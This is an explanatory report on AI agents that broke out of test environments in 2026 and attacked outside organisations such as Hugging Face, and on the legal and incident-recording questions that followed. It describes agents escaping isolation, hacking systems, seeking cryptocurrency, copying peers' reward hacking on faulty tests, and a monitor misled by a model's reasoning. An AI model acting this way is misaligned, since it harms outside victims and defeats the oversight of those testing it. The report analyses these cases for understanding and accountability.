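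*OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* criticises OpenAI's technical report for including almost none of the models' reasoning. The criticism of the report is fair, but OpenAI quoted some of the reasoning in an accompanying post, and Wijk and colleagues quoted far more.

Out-Law mentions a more cynical view, that the incidents were a publicity stunt to show how powerful the models were. This is hard to believe in OpenAI's case, because Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI had connected its own agents to it.

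### What many agents add

Each of Anthropic's incidents involved a single agent, so a break-in doesn't require a group. But a group can turn one agent's discovery into everyone's. Suppose 1,200 agents each have a one in 1,000 chance of finding a way into a company. If they work separately, an average of 1.2 will get in. If any agent that succeeds tells all the others, the expected number is

1,200 × (1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰) ≈ 840,

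because there is about a 70% chance that at least one succeeds. These numbers are invented, but Hugging Face's experience was similar. After one agent shared a discovery on the morning of 11 July, hundreds of others switched to the attack, and over 90% of the 533 agents then active on the message board took part. Some agents even ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own task, so that the others could learn from the result.

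Agents can also influence one another's behaviour. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), Vaid gave agents programming problems with one faulty test. They could submit correct code that failed the test, report the fault, or cheat by writing code to pass it, which the instructions forbade. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of accepted and rejected work, 33% cheated in the first round.

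The record was still empty in that round, so those agents had no cheating teammate to copy. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence in the team instructions that said code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. When single agents received the same sentence, they cheated in 30 of 68 cases, or 44%. The wording explains the initial increase better than working in a team does.

Agents were more likely to cheat when they had a teammate's cheating to copy. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheating accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

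The agent that justified attacking Hugging Face with "peers doing it" fits this pattern, as does another that hesitated to run unauthorised code there but went ahead after a fellow agent posted "GO". The high rate of participation is weaker evidence of influence, because many agents were already looking for a way to cheat when they found the message board.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan et al., 2026) found that agents working in teams on software and consulting tasks made fewer checks than single agents, and more often ignored a problem or left it to someone else. Naming one agent as safety lead reliably helped, but letting agents talk in a group chat or criticise each other's work did not. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had no such lead. Criticism did work at least once, when an agent dropped a proposal to email a dataset's owner to ask for access after another agent objected that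 this would be manipulative.

### How this differs from a break-in by a person

A break-in by AI agents has much the same immediate effect on the victim as one by a human. Hugging Face had to lock out an intruder and find out what had been taken, and it published its account without knowing who was responsible. A human thief might then sell the data or demand a ransom, while the agents seem to have taken it only for the test. But once GPT-5.6 Sol agents had put private data in a public dataset, other people could have used it for any purpose.

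The agents' motive also makes their victims harder to predict. Opus 4.7 attacked a company because of its name, and Mythos 5 entered the database of a security company that had only installed a package to check it. A business therefore can't judge its risk of such accidents by considering who would profit from robbing it.

The agents in these tests had no right to enter their victims' systems, whereas the coding agents that deleted databases already had valid access to those databases. That makes the agents in these tests more like ordinary intruders, and standard defences such as strong passwords can help against them. Unlike most intruders, they depended on someone else's computers. OpenAI and Anthropic paid for every step and could have stopped the attacks at any time if they had been watching.

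That dependence makes some remedies easier. A developer can shut down its model, retrain it and warn the victims. OpenAI locked away the prototype and delayed its largest training runs, and Anthropic notified the organisations its models had attacked. Victims can also make demands of a known company. According to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*, Clement Delangue asked OpenAI to release the details of the attack and provide $100 million worth of computing for cyber defence. The developer can also face legal action, such as the case California has brought against OpenAI.

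### Misaligned models or failed containment

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* concludes that the cause of Anthropic's incidents "was not a model deciding to break out". That is right about how the models reached the internet, because the connection was already open. The strongest example is the early version of Opus 4.6, which tried to abort its task eight times, but an error in Anthropic's software prevented the command from working, and the model went on to break in. But the open connection doesn't explain what Mythos 5 did once it was online, including searching for cryptocurrency to spend. At OpenAI, the agents broke through the isolation themselves, so their misalignment partly caused the containment failure.

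The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave its agents internet access and disabled some safety filters during testing, according to its *Incident Report*. In late July 2026, the agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* attributes 17 of the actions to Mythos 5 and two to GPT-5.6 Sol. The attempts failed, and Willison (2026) quotes AISI as saying that it knows of no real-world harm. AISI's instructions were partly at fault because they did not tell the agents what they were forbidden to do online, though the agents took no such actions in the other 112 runs.

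Both explanations have experimental support. In Anthropic's simulated hacking task, the rate of severe harm ranged from 12% to 82% depending on the model, although the scenario was the same. In OpenAI's tests, the standard safeguards reduced the same model's misbehaviour more than a hundredfold. A break-in during a test requires both failures:

P(break-in) = P(model reaches real systems) × P(it attacks, once it has reached them).

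Suppose isolation fails in one run in 1,000, and the model then breaks into an outside company in 80% of those cases. In 100,000 runs there would be 80 break-ins. A better model that did this in 30% of cases would reduce the number to 30, while keeping the original model and making isolation ten times as reliable would reduce it to eight. Isolation is therefore the better first investment for tests, just as permissions and backups are for companies that use coding agents. This calculation underestimates the break-ins by a model that looks for ways out, because such a model also makes isolation more likely to fail.

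Isolation is much less useful after release, since many agents need the internet for their tasks. Safety then depends on the model's behaviour and on the filters and monitors around it, and the model's biased reasoning can mislead a monitor too. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. With that reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about half.

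## Who is legally responsible when no person intended the harm

In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about fares to his grandmother's funeral. It told him he could buy a full-price ticket and apply for the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. The airline's policy required passengers to apply before they flew, so Air Canada refused the discount. Moffatt took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. In February 2024 the tribunal ordered the airline to pay him 812.02 Canadian dollars.

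Air Canada's main defence was that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" that in effect made the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", as quoted in Barry Sookman's *moffatt v air canada a misrepresentation by an ai chatbot* (2024). The second phrase, the best known from the case, is Rivers's paraphrase of the airline's argument, although a BBC article quoted in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) attributes it to the airline. Rivers found that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

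To win, Moffatt had to prove more than that the chatbot gave a wrong answer. According to the law firm Lerners, the tribunal found that the airline owed him a duty of care, that the chatbot's statement was untrue or misleading, that the airline had made it negligently, and that he had relied on it and lost money as a result. The airline disputed his reliance because the chatbot had linked to a page with the correct policy, but the tribunal thought it reasonable to believe the chatbot.

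The decision doesn't bind other courts, and the tribunal apparently heard no evidence about how the chatbot worked or who had built it. The case was also easy, because one company had published a false statement about its own prices. Deciding who should pay is harder when several companies contributed to the system and none of them expected what it did.

### What California stops defendants from arguing

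California legislators knew about Moffatt's case when they considered a law against the same defence. Section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the system autonomously caused the plaintiff's alleged harm. The Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant who had succeeded with that argument, so the law mostly blocks a defence that courts would probably have rejected anyway.

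Plaintiffs still have to prove every element of their case. Defendants may still present evidence on causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of "any other person or entity". Software is presumably neither a person nor an entity, so a jury could divide fault among a developer, a deployer and a careless user, but could not assign any to the agent.

Legislators added these exceptions after the spring of 2025. TechNet, an industry group, had objected that the bill would stop companies from arguing about foreseeability and user error, and so risk making them strictly liable for anything their AI did. The final text meets that objection but makes the law's effect less clear. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) quotes another committee's view that the bill sought to prevent defendants from claiming that an AI had acted unforeseeably.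 The law as passed expressly lets them offer evidence for that claim.

If a coding agent deletes a customer's data, its developer can't argue that the agent did it and the company didn't, but it can argue that no competent developer would have expected the deletion. This second argument accepts that the company is the right defendant but denies that it was careless. A jury may hear much the same account of the agent's surprising behavior in support of either argument. Developers can also still argue that a user misused the system, as OpenAI argued about Adam Raine's use of ChatGPT, because that defense concerns a person's conduct.

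### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta rejects the idea that a "rogue" system was to blame and calls the break-in "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face". He alleges that it was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. No court has ruled on his allegations.

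Bonta also alleges that OpenAI knew its models "do not behave predictably". This does not necessarily help the defence, because negligence law normally requires only the general kind of harm to be foreseeable. Nobody could have predicted that the agents would choose Hugging Face on 11 July, but a developer that tests how well its models hack, with their safeguards switched off, can predict that they may attack somebody if they get out. An OpenAI team had also noticed agents reaching the internet in May, which supports the state's case that the harm was foreseeable.

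Bonta alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He contrasts this with the 27 incidents the company had disclosed publicly, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If both figures are right and count the same kind of event, more than 50 incidents were not public. The total doesn't show how serious they were, because losing control could mean that an agent opened a forbidden web page or that it broke into a hospital. The dates also matter, because only incidents before July could have warned OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack. Any later incidents are evidence that the danger continues.

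The state makes two claims. One is under the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising secure test environments and robust monitoring that it did not provide. The other is public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a whole community shares. Governments have traditionally used it against things like pollution and blocked roads. In 2017 a California appeals court largely upheld an order making three companies pay to deal with lead paint in older homes, because they had promoted the paint despite knowing its dangers.

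A nuisance claim suits the state's purpose because a judge can order OpenAI to change how it tests models, which matters more here than compensating one victim. The claim is harder to make because the known damage fell on Hugging Face and a limited number of others. Bonta therefore relies on the risk to the public, arguing that any service that depends on a computer or an internet connection could be harmed in the future. The court will have to decide whether exposing the public to this risk already interferes with a public right.

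The possible penalty is $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted 80 losses of control as one violation each, the two OpenAI entities named in the suit would owe

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000.

If it instead counted one violation for each of a million customers who had read a misleading promise, they would owe $5 billion. The claims about what OpenAI told the public could therefore cost the company far more than the claims about what its agents did. The state also wants any profits from the alleged violations.

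OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab had identified. He also pointed to the company's published investigations and strengthened safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Those steps are relevant to whether a judge needs to order further changes, but they came after the attack.

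The comparison with other labs is a weak defence. In *The T.J. Hooper*, an American case from 1932, two tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Most tugs didn't carry radios either, but the court held the owners liable because a whole industry can be careless. If every major lab had identified the problem before July, the attack would also be more foreseeable.

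The two sides disagree about how much OpenAI has cooperated. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, reports that Bonta accused the company of answering his subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and a few dozen redacted messages. Pusateri said that OpenAI had engaged constructively and would continue to. This dispute affects the rest of the case because OpenAI holds most of the evidence about what it knew.

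### The earlier private suit and the FTC

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York non-profit, had sued OpenAI over the same attack on 29 September. The group wants a court order barring the company and its agents from entering computers without authorisation, and is not seeking damages. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

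LASST also relies on the Unfair Competition Law, which lets a plaintiff treat a violation of another statute, here California's anti-hacking law, as an unlawful business practice. Hugging Face is not a party, so LASST has to show that the attack harmed LASST itself. It says it had to divert staff and money to deal with the hack. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023. LASST also cites section 1714.46, but that section concerns harm "to the plaintiff", and OpenAI may argue that the section doesn't cover an organisation its agents never attacked.

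In October, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations, CBS News reported. It is using its existing power over unfair or deceptive practices, which suggests it doesn't think it needs a new AI law to act.

### Hacking law and the missing intent

If an employee of OpenAI had broken into Hugging Face, prosecutors would have had a familiar case. The main federal statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation. A company can be guilty if an employee commits such a crime on its behalf. A person who deliberately uses an AI agent to break in is also guilty, because they intended the break-in.

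No person intended the summer's attacks. In *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026), Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, says that whatever an agent may have intended would be "pretty hard to attribute to the companies". Michael Zweiback, a former federal prosecutor, thinks the Justice Department has statutes it could use against a company that tested its agents recklessly. The Act punishes recklessly causing damage, but only where someone first gained access intentionally, so recklessness in running a test isn't enough by itself.

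LASST tries to avoid this problem by alleging that OpenAI's staff caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). Under the US Supreme Court's 2011 test, wilful blindness means believing that a fact is very probably true and deliberately avoiding confirmation of it. Going by OpenAI's account, its handling of the warning signs in May looks more like negligence. Internal messages could point to wilful blindness if they show that managers suspected an escape and chose not to check.

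FBI director Kash Patel has suggested that the bureau would concentrate on people who create models to commit crimes, which would exclude every developer in these incidents. The limit is reasonable, since prison is a severe response to an accident. But it means that courts have to rely mostly on civil law to assign responsibility when an AI system breaks into a company by its own decision.

### A flooded bakery under three legal theories

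*Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question. In a hypothetical case, a garden centre uses an AI agent to water its plants. During a heatwave, the agent leaves the taps running all night, though nobody told it to, and floods the bakery next door, causing $40,000 of damage.

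In negligence, the bakery has to prove that someone failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the flood. The American judge Learned Hand expressed the standard as a formula in 1947. A precaution is reasonable, and leaving it out is careless, if

B < P × L,

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose an emergency valve would have prevented the flood and costs the garden centre $1,000 a year. If such a flood has a 5% chance of happening each year, the expected loss is 0.05 × $40,000 = $2,000. The garden centre should have bought the valve, and it has to pay. If the chance is 1%, the expected loss is only $400. The garden centre was then careful enough, and the bakery bears the whole $40,000.

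Product liability concerns the agent's design rather than the garden centre's behaviour. The bakery sues the developer and has to show that the agent is a product and that a defect in it caused the damage. Suppose the developer could have programmed the agent to close any tap after an hour, at a cost of $5 per customer. This precaution would be well worth its cost even if the chance of a flood were only 1% a year, so the design is defective. The bakery doesn't have to prove that anyone at the company was careless. Under one of California's tests, once the bakery has shown that the design caused the flood, the developer has to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks.

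Lawyers often call product liability "strict" because it doesn't depend on carelessness, but the plaintiff must still prove that the product was defective. For activities such as blasting with explosives or keeping a tiger, the victim only has to prove that the activity caused the harm. If the law treated running a watering agent the same way, the garden centre would have to pay for the flood even if it had been careful and the agent wasn't defective.

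| Theory | What the bakery has to prove | Who pays if the yearly risk is 5%? | Who pays if it is 1%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence by the garden centre | It failed to take reasonable care | The garden centre | Nobody, so the bakery bears the loss |
| Product liability | The agent is a product with a defect | The developer | The developer |
| Strict liability for a dangerous activity | The agent's watering caused the flood | The garden centre | The garden centre |

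Courts would be very unlikely to apply the last of these to watering plants, because they reserve it for uncommon activities that stay highly dangerous even when people take care. Testing a model's hacking ability with its safeguards switched off is a much better candidate. Jack Nelson of the software company Ivanti told Tucker that a tiger's owner is responsible for not putting a lock on the cage, and that this is "probably a decent framework" for AI models. His comparison supports a stricter rule than the one he describes. Blaming the owner for a missing lock is a negligence argument, but the law generally holds a tiger's owner liable even if the cage was securely locked.

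The lawyer Donald Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is adequate if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk that agents pose to third parties. He is right to ask, because in the 1% case the garden centre saves the price of a valve and benefits from the agent, while its neighbour bears the remaining risk and gets nothing in return. Strict liability would correct that, but it would also make careful companies pay for accidents they could not have prevented at a reasonable price, which might keep useful agents off the market. The argument for strict liability is strongest where the victims are outsiders and the possible damage is large.

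The result would be different again if a human employee had left the taps on, because an employer has to pay for harm that an employee carelessly causes in the course of the job, even if the employer did nothing wrong. The garden centre would owe the bakery $40,000 if a gardener left the taps on but, in the 1% case, nothing if an agent did. This gives businesses a reason to replace people with software even where the software is no safer. Courts could remove the difference by judging the agent's act as they would judge a gardener's and making the business pay for the harm. They would then have to decide when an agent has gone so far outside its task that the business is no longer liable, a question the Assembly committee raised about "rogue" AI.

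Plaintiffs rarely rely on one legal theory. The *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), another California case, includes strict product liability and negligence claims, each for both design and failure to warn. Florida's ten claims against OpenAI include two for negligence, two for product liability and one for public nuisance, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*. Combining theories protects plaintiffs if a court rules that a chatbot is a service rather than a product, because that ruling would end the product liability claims but not the negligence claims.

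### The EU's new rules on defective software

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, Directive 2024/2853, treats most software as a product, including AI systems and programs that customers use over the internet. The directive has been in force since December 2024, but it applies only to products put on the market or into service from 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. The 1985 rules continue to cover older products. If a country misses the deadline, its courts should interpret existing law in line with the directive where they can, but a victim generally can't rely on a directive directly against a private company.

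Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning after its sale. According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Bonta takes a similar position against OpenAI.

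Victims still have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, which is hard when only the developer understands the system. Under the directive, a court can order the company to disclose evidence, and has to presume a defect if the company refuses. The court also has to presume a defect or a causal link if the victim has shown that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. Patients trying to prove that a biased score harmed them could need this help, though the directive doesn't cover every kind of loss they might suffer.

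Developers can still escape liability if they prove that scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, a defence that matters especially for AI. Member states may remove this defence in some circumstances. The test is what experts could have known, so a developer's own ignorance is no excuse. After the disclosures of 2026, developers would struggle to argue that an agent's tendency to exceed its permissions could not have been discovered.

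The directive also has large gaps. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property or lost data. Property and data used only for work are excluded. The bakery could not claim, but a neighbour whose sofa was ruined could. Neither PocketOS nor the company Hugging Face could have recovered its losses under these rules. OpenAI had also never put its research prototype on the market. A separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made negligence claims over AI easier to prove, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025. Businesses harmed by another company's agent therefore depend on contracts and each country's ordinary law.

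### The responsibility gap

Compensation doesn't settle whether anyone deserves blame. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that there may be nobody to blame when a machine that learns causes harm.

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which requires them to be able to predict its behaviour.
2. A learning machine changes its own rules through experience, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict what it will do.
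3. Therefore neither of them is responsible for what it does, and the machine is not a moral agent that could be responsible instead.

Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't close. In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow similarly argued that it would be unfair to blame the programmer, the commanding officer or the machine itself for a war crime that an autonomous weapon had chosen to commit.

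People can be responsible for harm even if they had no control when it happened. A drunk driver may have no control over the car at the moment of the crash, but is responsible for having chosen to drink and drive. In the same way, a developer who releases a system knowing that it is unpredictable is responsible for taking that risk. Matthias would excuse the developer because the system is unpredictable, while Bonta blames the developer for releasing it despite knowing this. Bonta has the better argument wherever the developer knew of the danger and had a safer option.

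The second step is also weaker than in 2004. Developers can't predict each action of a large language model, but they can run it thousands of times and measure how often it does something harmful. An airline can't predict which flight will have an engine failure either, but we expect it to know how often engines fail and to maintain them accordingly.

Other philosophers deny the gap on different grounds. Deborah Johnson, in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015), argues that whether anyone is responsible for an artificial agent depends on the arrangements people make while developing it. Any gap would then be one that developers and lawmakers had allowed and could have avoided. Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), argues that holding someone responsible covers several practices, such as demanding an explanation, judging character and imposing consequences,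 and that these practices are flexible enough to deal with AI.

Their arguments still leave some cases in which nobody is to blame. Suppose the garden centre, the developer and everyone else involved took all reasonable care, and the agent flooded the bakery anyway. Nobody would deserve blame, just as nobody does when a healthy tree falls in a storm, and few people see that as a moral crisis. John Danaher, in *Robots, law and the retribution gap* (2016), worries that people will still want to punish someone when a machine does serious harm, and may choose a scapegoat. That risk is a reason to investigate carefully, but it doesn't show that someone must always be guilty.

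A more practical problem arises when many people each contribute a little to the harm. One team trains the model, another removes its safeguards, a contractor sets up the test and a manager fails to read a warning. Each contribution would have been harmless without the others. The law can hold the company responsible for all of their actions, even if no individual did anything bad enough to deserve punishment.

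### Whether an AI system could be sued itself

Some lawyers have proposed making the AI system a legal person, as companies already are. A legal person can own property, make contracts, and sue or be sued. It doesn't have to be conscious or morally responsible. In *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* (1992), Lawrence Solum considered whether an AI could act as a trustee and pointed out that insurance could cover its mistakes. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, under which they would have to compensate for any damage they caused. More than 150 experts signed an open letter against the idea in 2018, and the Commission did not take it up.

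The practical argument for personhood is that victims would have a definite defendant, without having to work out which of several companies had been careless. Simon Chesterman, whom the Assembly committee quotes, notes that a company's rights and obligations can be traced to human agency, and that truly autonomous AI would challenge this. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein make a different argument in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024). They propose letting future systems with their own goals hold property and make contracts, so that the systems would have something to lose by turning against people.

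The main objection is that treating an AI as a legal person could shield the people behind it from liability. If the watering agent were a separate person with $5,000 in its account, the bakery would recover only $5,000 of its $40,000 loss, and the garden centre could avoid paying the other $35,000. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant raised this danger in *Of, for, and by the people* (2017). The legal scholar Michael Duffy, quoted by the Senate committee, warns against letting those who have profited from AI avoid liability for its consequences.

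Lawmakers could require an agent's owner to insure it as easily as they could make the agent a legal person and require it to carry enough insurance itself. Personhood would not clearly be more useful where nobody can find the owner, as happened at first with the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh. Suing that agent would have gained him nothing unless somebody had already put money in its name, and a law that could force an operator to do that could also force the operator to register.

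## How common such harm is in incident records

Lawsuits cover only part of the harm that AI systems cause, and nobody keeps a complete count of the rest. The closest substitutes are three public collections of incidents: the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Roughly half the cases in the AI Incident Database seem to involve no intent to harm. None of the three collections can be used to work out how often AI systems cause harm when people use them.

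### How the databases collect cases

People submit news articles, court filings and other documents to the AI Incident Database, and its editors decide which ones describe an incident. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated. Editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. A near harm counts only if something outside the system prevented the damage. A robot that moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power qualifies, but one that detects the fault and shuts itself down usually doesn't. The editors include deliberate misuse as well as failures, and record allegations without ruling on whether they are true.

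AIAAIC's editors also choose cases by hand, and they collect controversies as well as incidents. The OECD uses software instead. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service scans more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort about 1,000 AI-related events a day into incidents, hazards (where harm was only possible) and events that are neither. About 1 to 3% of those events qualify as an incident or hazard. The software adds articles to an event for four days, so later coverage can create a second entry for the same event.

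*Whose Risks Count?*, by Simeon Allmendinger and colleagues, pools all three collections. After merging duplicates and removing news reports in which no harm occurred, they were left with 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to early September 2026. Of these, 6,129 came only from the OECD monitor, so the pooled figures mostly reflect what software finds in the news.

### How many cases had no attacker

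Hoffmann drew 200 incidents at random from the AI Incident Database and found that an AI failure had contributed to 89 of them, or about 45%. Allowing for sampling error, the share in the whole database was probably between 38% and 51%. In 48 cases she could not tell whether a user had misused an ordinary system or a developer had built one to do harm. She concluded that most incidents were unintentional, counting AI failures together with her two other unintentional mechanisms. She coded the cases herself and reports no check by a second coder.

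The MIT AI Risk Initiative uses a language model to classify incidents in the same database by entity (whether a human or an AI caused the harm), intent, and timing (before or after deployment). About half the incidents were intentional, and only 2% happened before deployment, the category that would include the 2026 break-ins during testing. Unintentional harm caused by an AI comes closest to harm from a system's own decision, but the initiative's written findings don't include a figure for it, and the split by entity appears only in an interactive chart. The initiative says its model agrees with experts about as well as two experts agree with each other, but it has not yet published the supporting article.

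Allmendinger and colleagues sorted their incidents by type of risk.

| Source | Cases | Sign of a failure by the system | Sign of a person's intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann | 200, at random | 45% involved an AI failure | 24% were misuse or harm by design, but unclear which |
| MIT AI Risk Initiative | AI Incident Database | No combined figure published | About 50% intentional |
| Allmendinger and colleagues | 9,001, from all three collections | 13% under system safety and failures | 43% under malicious actors and misuse |

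The 13% is much too low as an estimate of harm without an attacker. The remaining 44% of the 9,001 incidents fall under headings such as discrimination, privacy and misinformation, which don't show whether anyone meant harm. A biased hospital risk score, for example, would come under discrimination. On this coding, the share of incidents with no malicious person could be from about 13% to 57%.

Allmendinger and colleagues also coded every incident by whether someone had used the system within its intended purpose or misused it, which is a more useful distinction, but they don't report the totals. They did count where the harm first arose, though only for 1,901 incidents involving companies that file reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). About 58% of those harms arose in the system's own outputs or behaviour, 25% in people's interaction with it, and 17% in wider systems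 such as labour markets. The 58% doesn't apply to incidents in general, because this group leaves out incidents that involve no SEC-filing company, such as many scams by unidentified people. Malicious use makes up 43% of all the incidents but only 8% of this group.

They measured agreement between coders with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (p − c) / (1 − c),

where p is the share of cases on which two coders agree and c is the share on which they would agree by chance. If they agree on 90% of cases and chance alone would give 50%, kappa is 0.8. The main coder, a Claude model, scored 0.92 against a human on 100 incidents. Its agreement with a smaller Claude model was 0.88 to 0.90 on the type of risk but only 0.73 to 0.80 on where the harm arose. Two models from one developer may make the same mistakes, so the comparison with the human is the better test.

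Coders have particular trouble distinguishing harm caused by an AI system's own decisions from harm caused by people misusing it. In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to sort 869 incidents and found that malicious use and misinformation made up the largest share. In an earlier test on risks that experts had already sorted, their method matched the experts 83% of the time. Most of the mismatches were risks it had labelled as malicious use, misinformation or system failure. The researchers thought many of these labels were defensible because the categories overlap.

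The split between accidental and intentional incidents has also changed over time. In an early coding of about 100 cases on the AI Incident Database, CSET labelled 72 as accidents. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, the proportion of intentional incidents has risen every year since 2021, and software that generates video, voices or images now accounts for about half of all reported incidents. Accidents may still be increasing even as their share falls. For example, if 60 of 100 incidents are unintended in one year and 120 of 300 in a later year, the share falls from 60% to 40% while the number doubles. The split also varies by kind of system, and most of the agent incidents that Wang, Alam and colleagues studied had no attacker.

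### One hacked chatbot in several categories

In April 2026, hackers tricked Meta's AI support chatbot into resetting passwords, which let them take over Instagram accounts. Some of the codes assigned to this case don't make it obvious that there was an attacker.

| Coding rule | Category | Does the category reveal an attacker? |
|---|---|---|
| Type of risk, in *Whose Risks Count?* | Security vulnerabilities and attacks | Yes |
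| Broad group, in the same study | System failures | No |
| Where the harm arose, in the same study | Human interaction | No |
| Hoffmann's mechanisms | Attack on an AI system | Yes |

Allmendinger and colleagues count attacks on systems as "system failures", along with errors and unreliable behaviour, so a reader could easily mistake their total for a count of accidents. Coders also disagree about who deployed the chatbot. The AI Incident Database lists the hackers as deployers alongside Meta, while Allmendinger and colleagues follow the EU's legal definition and list only Meta. A ranking of deployers by number of incidents would therefore depend on which definition the coder used.

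The attack on Hugging Face creates the opposite problem, because no person intended the break-in. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* attributes it to a malfunction, and under the rules in *Whose Risks Count?* a system that misbehaves on its own doesn't count as malicious use. But someone classifying incidents by type of event could reasonably file it under cyberattacks. The OECD's AI-written explanation also describes it as a disruption of critical infrastructure, which is a doubtful label for a website that hosts AI models.

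### What press reports miss

No patient could have known from their own treatment that they had been passed over because of the hospital risk score, so none had a story to take to a journalist. Under Atherton and McGregor's rules, a statistical disparity with no identifiable events is an "issue", which editors keep separate from incidents. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) explains that such reports had piled up in the database's review queue because its definition of an incident required a specific event.

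A single database entry for a statistical harm may cover thousands of people. For example, American courts have used software called COMPAS to predict whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica's investigation covered more than 18,000 people with COMPAS scores, and Hoffmann thinks the software probably contributed to thousands of unjust decisions over two years. One entry can cover all of these decisions, while each wrongful arrest after a mistaken face match can have its own. Hoffmann found at least eleven such arrests in the database.

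Atherton and McGregor expect the database to overrepresent rich countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and English-language reporting, and to underrepresent harm inside private organisations or in routine administration. Many decisions that AI systems make without an attacker, such as who gets extra nursing care, are routine administration. The true share of harm without an attacker is therefore probably higher than the recorded share. It is hard to know how much higher, because harm with an attacker also goes unreported when fraud victims stay silent, as many do.

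Even a perfect sorting of the cases would not give a rate. The number of recorded incidents is

N × h × q,

where N is the number of times people use a system, h is the chance of harm each time, and q is the chance that a harm gets into the database. Suppose chatbot A has a billion conversations and 50 recorded incidents, while chatbot B has ten million conversations and five. A has ten times as many incidents, but B has ten times as many per conversation. If one in 100 of A's harms gets recorded and only one in 1,000 of B's, then B is really 100 times as dangerous per conversation. Aviation avoids this problem by measuring use. The AI Incident Database can report that deaths in air travel have fallen 81-fold since 1970 because the figure is adjusted for passenger miles. For most AI systems, outsiders know neither N nor q.

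### What companies report to investors

Companies could fill some of these gaps, but they rarely do so in their securities filings. Allmendinger and colleagues found that the company involved had reported the incident in only 33 of the 1,901 cases, or 1.7%. This figure excludes blog posts, press statements, and companies that were privately held, such as OpenAI, which was linked to more incidents than any company in the study except Alphabet.

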